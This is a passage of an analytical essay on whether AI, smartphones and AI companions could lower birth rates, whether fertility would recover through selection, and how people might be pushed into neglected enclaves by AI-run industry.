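The spread of smartphones is the closest thing to a test of whether digital substitutes for human company reduce births, because it was fast and took up time that young people had spent together. Two research teams tried to measure the effect in 2026, and the press covered their results widely.

From June 2007 until February 2011, an exclusive contract meant that Americans could buy an iPhone only with a subscription to the carrier AT&T, whose mobile broadband did not reach everywhere. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compared 914 counties where AT&T covered more than 90% of residents with 1,399 where it covered less than 10%. Between 2007 and 2011, the teenage birth rate fell by 26.0% in the high-coverage counties and by 13.8% in the low-coverage ones.

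Much of that gap could have other causes, because covered counties were much more urban. Myers and Hooper therefore gave more weight to the uncovered counties that best resembled the covered ones. One method matched counties on features such as race, urban population and voting, and the other on birth rate trends before the iPhone. Depending on the method, access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19, by 3.2–6.6% at ages 20 to 24, and by 2.7–3.6% at ages 30 to 34.

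Over those four years, annual births per 1,000 American women aged 15 to 44 fell by 6.2. Myers and Hooper attribute 2.1 to 3.2 of that drop, or 33–52%, to the iPhone. Over a woman's thirty childbearing years, that amounts to 0.06 to 0.10 fewer children. With fertility at 1.6 children per woman, a further drop of 0.1 would add about 0.2 percentage points to the long-run annual rate of population decline.

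In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Jennifer Dowd (2026) doubts that the iPhone caused the difference. She points out that AT&T favoured richer, more densely populated places when it built its network. The housing crash of 2008 hit cities especially hard, so births might have fallen faster there even without any phones. She also finds the effect implausibly large, because only about 12–13% of Americans in their early twenties owned an iPhone in 2011, and the phone had no app store for its first year.

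Myers and Hooper partly answer each objection. Because either partner could own the phone, it could affect about 27% of possible couples even at that level of ownership, and it could also affect friends who did not own one. But births among those couples would still have to fall by 14–37%. To address the housing crash, they repeated the analysis for counties covered by Verizon and Sprint, rival carriers that did not yet sell the iPhone, and found no effect for women under 25 in 2008 and 2009. If fast mobile coverage had merely marked places hit hard by the recession, births should have fallen in those counties too.

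Other checks are less reassuring. The method that matches counties on their features depends heavily on a few unusual places, and its comparison group carries about as much information as 77 counties. When Myers and Hooper tested a false iPhone release date of 2006, this method still showed a fall of about 4% in births to women aged 20 to 24. Their other method passed the same test, but it had only a few years of earlier birth rates to match. Myers and Hooper also found no effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if phones kept young people apart everywhere. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures. If it does, the estimated effect of the iPhone probably includes some of the effect of the recession.

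### Teenagers around the world

In their study of teenage births, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo looked for the same effect in 128 countries. They dated the arrival of smartphones in each country to the launch of the iPhone there or the year the country reached 80 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, whichever came later. In 19 rich countries, the typical teenage birth rate was falling by about 2.2% a year before this date, and several years later it was falling by 6.9% a year. The 2008 recession can't easily explain this, since teenage births also dropped sharply in Australia, which had no recession.

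One explanation for the timing is a coordination problem, since teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. While most of them meet in person, a phone is of limited use, but once enough of them are online, going out means missing the conversation. A gradual fall in phone prices could then produce a sudden change in behaviour. American time diaries fit this account. Between 2003 and 2019, the time teenagers spent socialising in person fell from 68 to 38 minutes a day, while computer leisure rose from 22 to 96 minutes.

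*Wide and Shallow* estimated the effect of mobile coverage on teenage births within the United States by comparing counties whose coverage differed because of their terrain, since hills and mountains make networks more expensive to build. It found that ten extra percentage points of 4G coverage went with a decline in teenage birth rates that was 9.8 percentage points larger between 2003 and 2018.

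This estimate depends heavily on whether it is adjusted for income. Rugged counties are poorer, and poverty affects teenage births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo left income out because they think better networks raise incomes, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect they want to measure. When they included income, the estimated effect of mobile coverage shrank by about 65%. If rugged counties are poorer mainly for reasons unrelated to phones, the smaller figure is more accurate.

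The two teams also disagree about older women. Myers and Hooper found effects into the thirties, while Hudson and Moscoso Boedo found almost none from the age of 25 in the typical country. But to remove the influence of recessions and policies, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo subtracted the change in each country's overall birth rate from the change at each age. Women over 25 have most of the babies in rich countries, so this subtraction would hide most of any fall in their births that phones caused.

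It is also unclear whether phones lowered births by keeping teenagers apart. In the national surveys that Myers and Hooper analysed, about 24% of women aged 15 to 19 had had sex in the past month in 2002, and 25% in the late 2010s. Contraceptive use at last sex rose from 84% to 94%, so better contraception explains the fall in births in this group more directly than less sex does. Among women aged 25 to 29, however, the share who had recently had sex fell from 75% to 61%, which fits the displacement idea much better.

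AFP's *Killing The Mood* (2026) reports that some researchers remain sceptical because American teenage births have been falling since the early 1990s. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo accept this and claim only that smartphones accelerated the decline. Many teenage pregnancies are unintended. If phones prevented them, the population would be smaller, but many of the women would have got what they wanted.

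### From phones to partners

A fall in teenage births alone could not shrink a population much. At the 2007 rate of 41.5 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 19, teenage births added only about 0.2 children per woman. Digital technology would shrink the population far more if it stopped adults from forming lasting relationships.

In *Wide and Shallow*, Hudson and Moscoso Boedo argue that phones make it easier to keep up many shallow connections, so people put less time into the few deep ones that lead to marriage and children. They built a model of how households divide their time and fitted it to American data. In the model, fertility would have fallen 43% less if the price of phones relative to other goods had stayed at its 2007 level.

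That figure holds only if the model correctly explains why people marry less. A model adjusted to match falling births and rising screen time will connect them whether or not one caused the other. The paper's comparison of Americans who turned 18 before and after fast mobile networks reached their counties is better evidence. The estimated effect of full coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 was a drop of 34 percentage points in the share of women who had ever married. This is implausibly large as an effect of phones alone. The women were also born between 1985 and 1995, so the youngest may have married later.

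Dating apps make partners easier to meet, but that does not seem to be enough to produce more couples. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite a study of Tinder's spread through American colleges, which found more casual sex but no change in long-term relationships.

### AI companions

AI companions could compete with human partners more directly than phones do. A phone mostly connects its owner to other people, while an AI companion is available at any hour, remembers what its user has told it, and rarely disagrees. Apps such as Replika and Character.AI let users choose or design a character, and some people use ordinary chatbots as companions.

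Trying an AI companion is common, but heavy use seems to be much rarer. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. In an analysis of ChatGPT conversations published the same year by OpenAI researchers and outside economists, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. That share excludes use of dedicated companion apps. Both studies are more than a year old, and use may have grown since.

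The best-known experiment is a four-week study of 981 people that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end but socialised slightly less. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people.

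The study gives only weak support to the idea that AI companions displace human company. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The average changes could also have had other causes, such as the season, because the study had no group without a chatbot. Four weeks is also far too short to show whether somebody gives up looking for a partner.

No published study appears to have measured whether AI companions change the number of births. A useful study would need to follow users and similar non-users for years, recording their relationships as well as their children. Companions might help some people find partners. A shy user, for example, could practise conversation before a date.

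### China's rules on companions

China has regulated AI companions nationally since 15 July 2026. Its rules cover services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft prohibited providers from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. It also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a guardian's consent before a minor could use a service for emotional companionship. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the final rules ban relationships between minors and AI, and require companies to warn a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental health crisis.

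These provisions concern dependence, safety and children. The Wall Street Journal and The Economist reported that Beijing feared people would fall in love with chatbots instead of having families, but the draft did not give a higher birth rate as its purpose. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Journal that officials did not want large numbers of people in relationships "that could take them out of the marriage market". He also mentioned addiction and psychological harm.

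The attribution is plausible, because the Chinese government openly wants more births and the draft encouraged companionship services for old people, who are past having children. But a government worried only about addiction and mental health might have written much the same rules, so they are poor evidence that companions already reduce births in China.

Sheehan imagines a future in which 15 million Chinese women have a chatbot as their partner and therefore no children. That would be about 5% of China's roughly 300 million women of childbearing age. If those 15 million would otherwise have had an average number of children, the country's fertility rate would fall from about 1.0 to 0.95. This drop would be noticeable, but much smaller than the one that has already happened in China without AI companions.

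### Children without an economic future

People might not want to bring up children who will never be needed. This is the hardest of the four causes to test, because no modern society has expected its children to have no work at all. It may instead raise births.

Economists attribute much of the historical fall in family size to the growing value of education, which led parents to have fewer children and spend more on each. In South Korea, competition over education has become so intense that many families pay for hours of private tuition after school. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) built a model of Korean families in which parents care how their children's education compares with other children's. Fertility in the model would be 28% higher if parents did not make this comparison.

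If AI made education useless for getting a job, parents might stop competing over schooling and be able to afford another child. But a 28% rise would bring South Korea's fertility only from 0.72 to about 0.92 children per woman. The competition could also shift from schooling to inheritance. If a child's prospects depended on inheriting shares in AI companies, parents would have a new reason to have one child instead of three.

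### What money and free time do

Lottery winners show how unearned money affects marriage and births. The economist David Cesarini and colleagues followed Swedish lottery players and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who won little or nothing. Since chance decided who won, later differences between the groups must come from the money. Men who won were more likely to marry and less likely to divorce, and they had more children. Women who won did not have noticeably more children, and were more likely to divorce in the first years after winning.

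This supports the view that money makes men more attractive as partners. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a public income for everyone, because winning the lottery makes a man richer than his rivals, but a payment that all men receive gives none of them an advantage.

Alaska avoids this problem, because almost every resident has received a yearly payment from the state's oil fund since 1982, usually between one and two thousand dollars. Researchers who compared Alaska with other states found that births rose after the payments began, especially among poorer women. Children receive the payment too, so each new baby brings its family more money. A universal income for adults alone might have a smaller effect. Most Alaskans of working age also kept their jobs, so the findings don't show what they would do without work.

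The pandemic gave many Americans more time at home. Births to women born in the United States rose above their earlier trend in 2021, partly among graduates, who could more often work from home. Free time was not the only change, because government payments also rose, and these parents still had jobs. People also spent more time on screens that year, but this did not prevent the rise in births.

People without paid work can still have large families. Many ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel study religious texts instead of taking a job, and women in their communities have more than six children on average. Their religion encourages large families, their wives often work, and studying brings them the respect that other men get from a career.

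### A supported population without work

If people had a secure and sufficient income, losing work would probably not by itself make them have far fewer children than people do today. Evidence from the Finnish couples, the Alaskan payments and the American robot study suggests that births don't fall much when family income is maintained. People would also have more time for children, and motherhood would no longer interrupt a career.

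The loss of relationships is a greater risk to births than the loss of income. If men without work lost standing and nothing replaced it, more people might stay single. People could also spend their extra free time on digital company instead of families. The smartphone studies make a modest effect of this kind plausible, but they can't establish its size, and AI companions could have a stronger or weaker effect than phones.

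Today's birth rates are already too low to keep the population stable. American women averaged about 1.62 children in 2023, and would need nearly 30% more to reach the replacement level of 2.1. Without immigration, the population would still eventually halve about every 130 years if money and free time raised that average by 10%, and about every 50 years if AI companions and weaker relationships lowered it to 1.4.

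The income would also have to seem safe for about twenty years, the time a couple must expect to support a child. An oil dividend or pension that voters defend may seem that safe, but a payment that depends on the goodwill of a few AI owners may not. Even if that payment were generous, people might be as cautious about having children as workers who expect to lose their jobs.

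## Whether falling births would correct themselves

Low birth rates would reduce humanity to a small fraction of its present size only if they lasted for many generations and hardly any group kept having large families. No country with good records has yet returned to replacement fertility after falling well below it. But those records cover only two or three generations, and the process most likely to bring a recovery would take longer.

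### How large families gain ground

People who want many children leave more descendants than people who want few. If children take after their parents in this respect, through genes or upbringing, natural selection makes the desire for a large family more common with each generation, and average fertility eventually rises.

In a hypothetical world of 8 billion people, 99% belong to groups that halve every generation and 1% belong to a group that doubles.

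| Generations | Halving groups (millions) | Doubling group (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,920 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 3,960 | 160 | 4,120 |
| 2 | 1,980 | 320 | 2,300 |
| 3 | 990 | 640 | 1,630 |
| 4 | 495 | 1,280 | 1,775 |
| 5 | 248 | 2,560 | 2,808 |
| 6 | 124 | 5,120 | 5,244 |
| 7 | 62 | 10,240 | 10,302 |

The total population starts to grow after the third generation, about 90 years in. By then the doubling group is more than half as large as the rest, so it adds more people than the others lose. The population returns to 8 billion after about 200 years, and nearly everyone alive then descends from the original 1%. If the doubling group had started at 0.1% of the population, the low point would have come two generations later, at about 500 million people.

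During the first two generations, an observer would struggle to tell this world from one heading for extinction. The population roughly halves each generation, and the group that will reverse the decline is still a small minority.

### A forecast based on heredity

In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) added selection to the UN's projection model. They used a heritability of 0.3, meaning that 30% of the variation in family size within a population comes from genetic differences. Most studies of families and twins in low-fertility countries put the figure between 0.2 and 0.4.

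Collins and Page's calculation starts from the fact that most children come from larger-than-average families. If three women have no children, two children and four children, the average is two, but the average child grows up in a family of 3.3. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the gap between these two averages always exactly one child. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility rises by 30% of this gap, or 0.3 children per woman, in each generation. A country at 1.5 would therefore return to 2.1 after two generations.

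In the median projection with selection for higher fertility, world fertility is 2.21 children per woman at the end of this century, compared with 1.82 without selection, and the population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion. Fertility rises to 2.46 in Europe and 2.67 in North America.

World fertility had already fallen to about 2.2 by 2026, more than seventy years earlier than this forecast. An earlier paper, *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012), proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad recovery to above replacement level. American fertility instead fell by 24% between 2007 and 2023.

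Collins and Page warned that new ways of living could hold fertility down, and gave robotics, artificial intelligence and very attractive virtual reality as examples. If enough such changes keep coming, selection for higher fertility could occur without ever raising the birth rate, because each step of selection takes a generation, while a new app can spread in a few years.

In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, the economist Hanson finds it suspicious that natural selection is supposed to reverse today's decline when it did not reverse earlier ones, including those he sees in ancient Greece and Rome. Collins and Page offer a partial explanation, which is that fertility seems to have been barely heritable before modern birth control, when couples had less choice about how many children to have, so selection had little effect on it.

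### Children who leave

A group with large families grows only if enough of its children stay and have large families too. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, express this as a simple condition. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks when

daughters per woman × share of daughters who keep the group's fertility < 1

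The example above assumes that every child stays in the doubling group. If a fifth of the group's children left in each generation and behaved like the majority, the world's population would fall to a low of 1.2 billion after four generations and would not regain 8 billion until after the ninth. If three fifths left, the group would shrink by a fifth each generation despite its large families (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), and the world's population would never recover.

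Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which people move both into and out of a high-fertility group. Women in the group average 1.2 daughters and other women 0.33. The group keeps 80% of its children and attracts 25% of everyone else's. The population still declines, but only by about 1% per generation. If the group kept 85% of its children, the population would grow. Selection for high fertility can therefore fail to prevent a decline, but a small change in the share of children who stay in the group can determine whether it does.

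Their second argument is that high-fertility groups are themselves having fewer children. They compared women born between the early 1950s and the late 1980s in 48 mostly developing countries, which account for 60% of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two countries. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural home. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between the generations born in the 1940s and the 1970s.

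Differences in family size have had a small effect on average fertility so far. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate that these differences raise it by only 4% in populations with fewer than three children per woman. At the American rate of 1.62, that is about 0.06 children per woman.

### The Amish and the Haredim

Two religious groups pass Arenberg's test by a wide margin. One is the Amish, North American Christians who avoid much modern technology. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 Amish, that they have five or more children per family, and that at least 85% of their young people join the church. A mother of five has about 2.4 daughters on average, and about two of them stay in the church, so the group doubles each generation.

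The Young Center, part of a Pennsylvania college, says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. Its population estimates for 2017 and 2026 imply a doubling time of 22 years, and growth over the latest year alone implies about 28. The number of church districts has grown faster, from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, according to the centre's *Population Growth* page. Donnermeyer's *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish* (2015) warns that some estimates count districts instead of people, and that writers often quote a doubling time without showing where it came from.

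The Haredim, Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, have even larger families. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) puts their fertility at 6.2 children per woman. About 13.5% of young Haredim leave and a few outsiders join, which lowers yearly growth from 3.85% to 3.45%. If the share who leave did not rise, Haredi fertility would have to fall to about 2.4 before the group stopped replacing itself.

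Haredi fertility in Israel fell from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, according to *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). At that pace, it would reach 2.4 only near the end of this century. Regev and Miletzky attribute the decline to the cost of living and to women taking more demanding jobs.

Researchers disagree about how fast the Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) share of Israel's population will grow, partly because they differ on how to identify who is Haredi. Cahaner and Malach count 1.45 million Haredim, while Regev and Miletzky count 1.31 million. The Israel Democracy Institute, which published Cahaner and Malach's figures, projects that almost one in four Israelis will be Haredi by 2050 (Tercatin, *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*). Regev and Miletzky expect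 the share to reach about 23% only in 2065, or 18% if Haredi fertility averages five children per woman until then.

These records weaken the claim that every high-fertility group is heading below replacement. But the Amish and Israel's Haredim together make up only about 0.02% of humanity. If they doubled in each generation while everyone else halved, the world's population would fall for about 180 years, to roughly 240 million, before growing again. Geruso and Spears cite simulations by Warren in which a small high-fertility group takes about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

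At their recent growth rate, the Amish would number a billion in about 250 years. Long before that, most of them would have to live without farms, and they might not keep the same customs. It is also unclear how the social pressure that holds a small community together would work among hundreds of millions of people.

Disempowerment could interfere sooner, because both groups depend on the world around them. Amish families found new settlements partly to get good farmland at reasonable prices, so they would suffer if AI-run industry made land expensive. Haredi families rely more on public money. Only 54% of Haredi men have jobs, and a third of Haredi families are poor. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably explains much of the recent growth in full-time religious study. Haredi parties won 14% of the vote in 2022, which helps protect that support as long as elections determine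 state spending.

On the other hand, people in these groups might cope unusually well with the end of paid work. Many Haredi men already get their status from religious study, and Amish communities that avoid computers have little exposure to AI companions. But the Haredim are becoming less isolated. The share of Haredi adults who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69%.

### What pro-birth policies have achieved

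Governments might raise birth rates without waiting for selection. The sharpest increase came from coercion in Romania, where the government banned most abortions and restricted contraception in 1966. Fertility jumped from 1.9 children per woman to 3.7 within a year. People then found ways around the rules, and fertility was back to about two by the early 1980s, although the ban remained until 1989. Thousands of women died after unsafe abortions.

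China's one-child policy suggests that governments also have less power to reduce births than people assume. The economist Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, notes that China's birth rate was already falling fast before the policy began in 1980, then rose, and did not fall back to its 1980 level until 1993. He doubts that the policy achieved much, though he accepts that officials forced women to have abortions. The birth rate makes the policy look less effective than it was, because the large generation born in the 1960s was reaching childbearing age in the 1980s. After China allowed all couples a second child, births rose briefly in 2016 and 2017, then fell steeply.

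Cash payments to parents can raise fertility, but not enough to bring it back to replacement level, about 2.1 births per woman. Quebec paid parents for each birth between 1988 and 1997, with up to 8,000 Canadian dollars for a third child. The economist Kevin Milligan estimated that this raised fertility by 12% on average, and by 25% among families eligible for the largest payment. Some of those parents may have had children earlier rather than having more of them. Hungary spent around 5% of its national income on families, and its fertility rose from 1.2 births per woman in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, but fell to about 1.4 by 2024.

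A lasting 12% rise would take American fertility from 1.62 to about 1.81 births per woman, which would slow the long-run population decline but not end it. Geruso and Spears say that no government has a plausible plan for returning fertility to the replacement level, because nobody yet knows why it is falling almost everywhere.

### Whether a state would pay for people it did not need

Governments today have a financial reason to encourage births, because future workers' taxes will help fund pensions. AI would remove this reason, just as it would remove the financial reason to fund schools.

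Governments would also have less military reason to raise births if machines did the fighting. Nationalist motives might last longer, since a government can want a large population out of pride, religion or rivalry with a neighbouring nation. Pressure from voters may matter most. Surveys in rich countries usually find that people want about two children, which is more than they have, so they might vote for child allowances to help them have the families they want. An economy made much richer by AI could easily afford generous allowances, but voters could secure them only if elections still controlled public spending.

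A government that considered its people a burden could also try to reduce births. India and China tried this in the twentieth century, when their leaders thought large populations were holding back development, and both violated human rights in doing so. A state that supported all its people without needing them could reach the same view and discourage births, perhaps by cutting the payment for each additional child.

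Artificial wombs could in principle allow births without pregnancy. Geruso and Spears mention robotic wombs and "synthetic nannies" only as something an optimist might hope for, and doubt that anyone should count on them within 300 years. Even if the technology worked, parents would still have to want children, or an institution would have to want more people and be willing to raise them. Longer lives would make little difference either, as the long-term projections showed, unless women could also have children later.

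### The mice of Universe 25

Popular accounts of falling birth rates often cite a mouse experiment called Universe 25 as proof that abundance itself ends reproduction. In July 1968 John B. Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, put four pairs of mice into a metal pen about 2.6 metres square. The pen had 256 nesting boxes, unlimited food and water, and no predators. Calhoun calculated that about 3,800 mice could nest there.

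At first the population doubled every 55 days. After it reached 620, on day 315, each doubling took about 145 days. It peaked at 2,200 on day 560, and the last pup that survived was born around day 600. Males without a place in the colony withdrew or fought, and mothers injured or abandoned their young. Some later males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", only ate, slept and groomed themselves. In June 1972 there were 122 mice left, all too old to breed. Mice that were moved to uncrowded pens did not recover normal breeding behaviour.

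Calhoun blamed the collapse of his mouse colony, Universe 25, on crowding rather than abundance. In the wild, young mice that find no territory move away, but in the enclosure they could not leave, and older mice already held every social position. Low human fertility does not follow this pattern, since Finland has fewer than 20 people per square kilometre and a fertility rate of about 1.3. Many newborn mice died in Universe 25, whereas countries with few births usually have very low infant mortality, and people there mostly prevent births on purpose.

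The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a population could recover through selection. Calhoun used an inbred strain of genetically near-identical mice, so selection had almost no inherited differences in breeding to act on. The mice also had no equivalent of the Amish church, which teaches its young to live differently from their neighbours.

Calhoun's most relevant idea for disempowerment is that young animals fail to develop normally when every social role is taken. He thought the same could happen to people. But people, unlike mice, can invent new roles, and those who lose their jobs can still become parents, scholars, musicians or members of a congregation. A single mouse colony is very weak evidence that they would not take up such roles.

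### Generations against decades

Low fertility and selection for higher fertility both take generations to change the world's population, while capable AI might transform society within decades. Projections to 2300 assume that people's reasons for having children will stay much the same, but such a transformation could overturn all of them.

Sumner compares AI to an event horizon, a boundary beyond which nobody can see. He imagines a future without superintelligence in which robots do almost all jobs and everyone lives like a billionaire. Fertility might fall further because people would have so many entertaining things to do. Or AI might make raising children cheaper and more enjoyable, and large families could give meaning to lives without work. Sumner thinks either extreme is possible, and admits that he understands little about fertility or AI.

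This is a good reason not to treat a population of one billion in 2340 as a forecast. It applies equally to the claim that the Amish or the Haredim will eventually restore human numbers, since that would take even longer. If AI progress stalled, as in another of Sumner's scenarios, present trends would again be a useful guide to future population.

The objection is weaker over shorter periods, because population momentum keeps numbers fairly predictable for a few decades. If AI took over most work and government by 2045, the world would have between eight and ten billion people at the time. Low fertility could greatly reduce that number only afterwards, when people might no longer control the incomes, land and public services that families need.

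## How people could be displaced into neglected enclaves

AI-run industry could displace even people with a secure income if it earned more than they did from the same land, power and water. They would probably end up where land is cheap because industry has little use for it, and where governments and firms have little reason to maintain services.

### How people lose a place to live

Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, is a small example of how prices do this. In November 2025, Amazon paid $700 million for about 189 acres in Prince William County, and an investment firm paid $615 million for 97 acres in neighbouring Loudoun County, according to Pro Builder's *How Data Centers Are Impacting Housing Supply*. That is $3.7 million and $6.3 million an acre, compared with median land prices of about $94,000 and $125,000 in the two counties.

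These medians exaggerate the gap. NAHB, the US home builders' association, has an interest in cheaper building land, but its article *Servers Over Shelter* concedes that the medians cover whole counties and are not a perfect comparison with sites ready for development. The price history of Amazon's site is a better guide. According to CoStar's *Amazon buys $700 million site in Virginia as data center demand surges*, a home builder had assembled a 270-acre tract that included the site for $51.3 million a few years earlier. That was about $190,000 an acre, so the price per acre rose roughly twentyfold.

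In March 2026, a developer reportedly offered homeowners in one Loudoun neighbourhood about $4.4 million an acre, or $1.1 million for a quarter-acre lot. Displacement on these terms makes owners richer, as long as there is somewhere else to buy. Tenants would get nothing, and would have to compete for new homes with neighbours who had just sold theirs.

Taxes can force out owners who don't want to sell. At a tax rate of 1%, the owner of an acre valued at $94,000 owes $940 a year. If the tax office valued the acre at Amazon's price, the bill would be $37,000. Many governments limit such increases or tax farmland on its present use, but they could change those rules. They could also rezone land for industry, buy it compulsorily, or pay a basic income too small to cover rent outside remote regions.

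Services in the places people move to could then become harder to sustain. Suppose a clinic costs $1 million a year to run. That is $100 per resident if 10,000 people live there, but $500 if only 2,000 do, and a government that gains nothing from those residents may close it. The people most able to leave go first, which raises the cost per person for those who stay.

### Duvenaud's comfortable period

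Duvenaud said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that he expects this process to be pleasant at first. Goods and services become much cheaper and better, and people may live in luxury apartments for a long time with little pressure to take anything more from them. The danger comes after the machine economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. He thinks this could be land or power but isn't sure which.

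A family that had opted out of the economy and lived happily on its own acre could seem "criminally decadent" to anyone who would rather use the land and energy for simulated beings. Duvenaud compares this to the argument people make today that property taxes are good because they push older owners out of houses that are too big for them and make room for young families.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that machines could leave half of Earth's surface to people and give up almost nothing, because Earth is tiny compared with the rest of the solar system. He would therefore expect some agreement to protect people's share. Duvenaud asked who would make that agreement. He compared people to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A unified government that valued monkeys could protect the forest, but if the city grows one plot at a time, somebody eventually lives next door and wants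 the last piece.

The monkey comparison shows how a trivial cost to the whole economy could still be a large gain for one neighbour. It also suggests that the outcome depends on politics, since governments today protect forests from neighbours who would like to build on them. Duvenaud accepts that people and machines might set up strong global coordination, and that AI could make agreements easier to enforce, but he worries that people may lose their influence first. He also admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would not go on collecting a small rent forever.

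Wiblin also suggested that if every child received a guaranteed income, the people paying for it would want to restrict reproduction. Duvenaud agreed that unrestricted growth would be unstable in the long run. A well-supplied enclave could therefore still shrink if its supplier limited births to below the replacement rate.

### Hanson's retired humans

The economist Robin Hanson described a more orderly separation in his book about "ems", software copies of individual human brains that work like people but can run much faster. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he predicted that all humans would quickly have to retire but would be rich as a group. Ems would gather in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the planet to humans, "at least for a while".

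Hanson (2016) calculates in *The Age of Em* that ems running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk without a noticeable delay, so their cities would be dense. Humans would live outside these cities and support themselves with their investments. Their share of the world's wealth would fall even as their total wealth rose quickly.

This is relative disempowerment with geographical separation, and nothing in it would make the human population fall. Hanson thinks ems would probably respect human property for the same reasons that workers today rarely rob pensioners: robbery would endanger legal and financial systems that everyone uses, and many workers have personal ties to pensioners. But people who owned nothing would not share in this wealth, and Hanson advises everyone to acquire assets or insurance in advance. A neglected enclave would be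 more likely to form among people without assets or insurance.

The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book for Econlib (2016), doubted that the arrangement would last. Ems would experience about a thousand years in each calendar year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% per calendar year. This figure assumes 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995^100 = 39%) and treats each as an independent risk, which may be wrong if later generations inherit stable laws. Caplan himself thought that employers would select ems for docility and that ems would pose no serious threat.

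The speeds Hanson describes also weaken Wiblin's point about space. A one-year journey would feel like a thousand years to a typical em, which Hanson expects to strongly discourage space travel. Fast machines might therefore prefer nearby land on Earth to land on another planet.

Hanson expects the em economy to double every few weeks or months and the whole era to last perhaps a year or two, and he does not claim to know what would come next. Low birth rates could not reduce the human population much in that time, so his book is little help in predicting an enclave's population over several generations. Hanson also assumes that brain emulation arrives before other software comes close to human ability, but so far language models have advanced much faster than emulation.

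### What data centres use now

Both accounts concern an economy much larger than today's. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of world demand. If their use kept growing at that pace, by the mid-2050s it would match the whole world's electricity use in 2030. This is not a forecast, but it shows how soon data centres' small share of demand could become large.

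The land involved is smaller still. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, measured the site of Meta's Hyperion data centre at about 11 square kilometres and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 3.5. The blogger Masley estimates that by 2028, all US data centres, the land around them and their power plants will cover at most 2,400 square miles. That is at most 5% of the land Americans use to grow crops for ethanol, and about 0.08% of the contiguous United States. Seven doublings would bring that last share to about 10%, which would take 35 years at one doubling every five years, or less than a year at Hanson's rate.

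Data centres' water use can matter locally long before it matters nationally. A study reported in the Lincoln Institute's *Data Drain* put their water use in Texas at 49 billion gallons in 2025, roughly what 1.6 million Americans use at home in a year. Texas has about 31 million people.

So far, data centres have not turned nearby neighbourhoods into places nobody wants to live. In Northern Virginia, homes closer to data centres tended to sell for more, according to Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025). This is only a correlation, since data centres may be built in the same well-connected districts that home buyers prefer. The IEA says data centres don't always raise electricity prices. They can where supply is tight, but where there is spare capacity, they help spread its cost over more customers.

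Today's figures therefore show that AI companies can outbid home builders for particular sites, but not that people are running out of places to live. Evidence of what happens to people after displacement has to come from cases unrelated to AI.

### Native American reservations

Estimates of the Native population of what is now the mainland United States before Europeans arrived range from about one million to more than five million. The 1900 US census counted about 237,000, close to the population's lowest point. Epidemics, wars, forced removals and the destruction of the bison herds caused most of this decline, and much of it happened before the government confined people to reservations, so we can't use the decline to estimate the effects of neglect.

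The following decades are a better test. People on reservations were poor, tuberculosis was common, and in 1928 the Meriam Report, a government-commissioned survey, found their health services badly short of money and staff. They also kept losing land. An 1887 law divided many reservations into family plots and opened the "surplus" to settlers. Once a family held full title to its plot, it owed property tax, and many families sold their land or lost it for unpaid taxes. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934.

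The population nevertheless grew, because births exceeded deaths. The census counted about 343,000 Native Americans in 1950, 45% more than in 1900. The count for 2020 was 3.7 million, or 9.7 million including people who also reported another race. Much of the later increase comes from people changing the race they report, which the census has let them choose for themselves since 1960.

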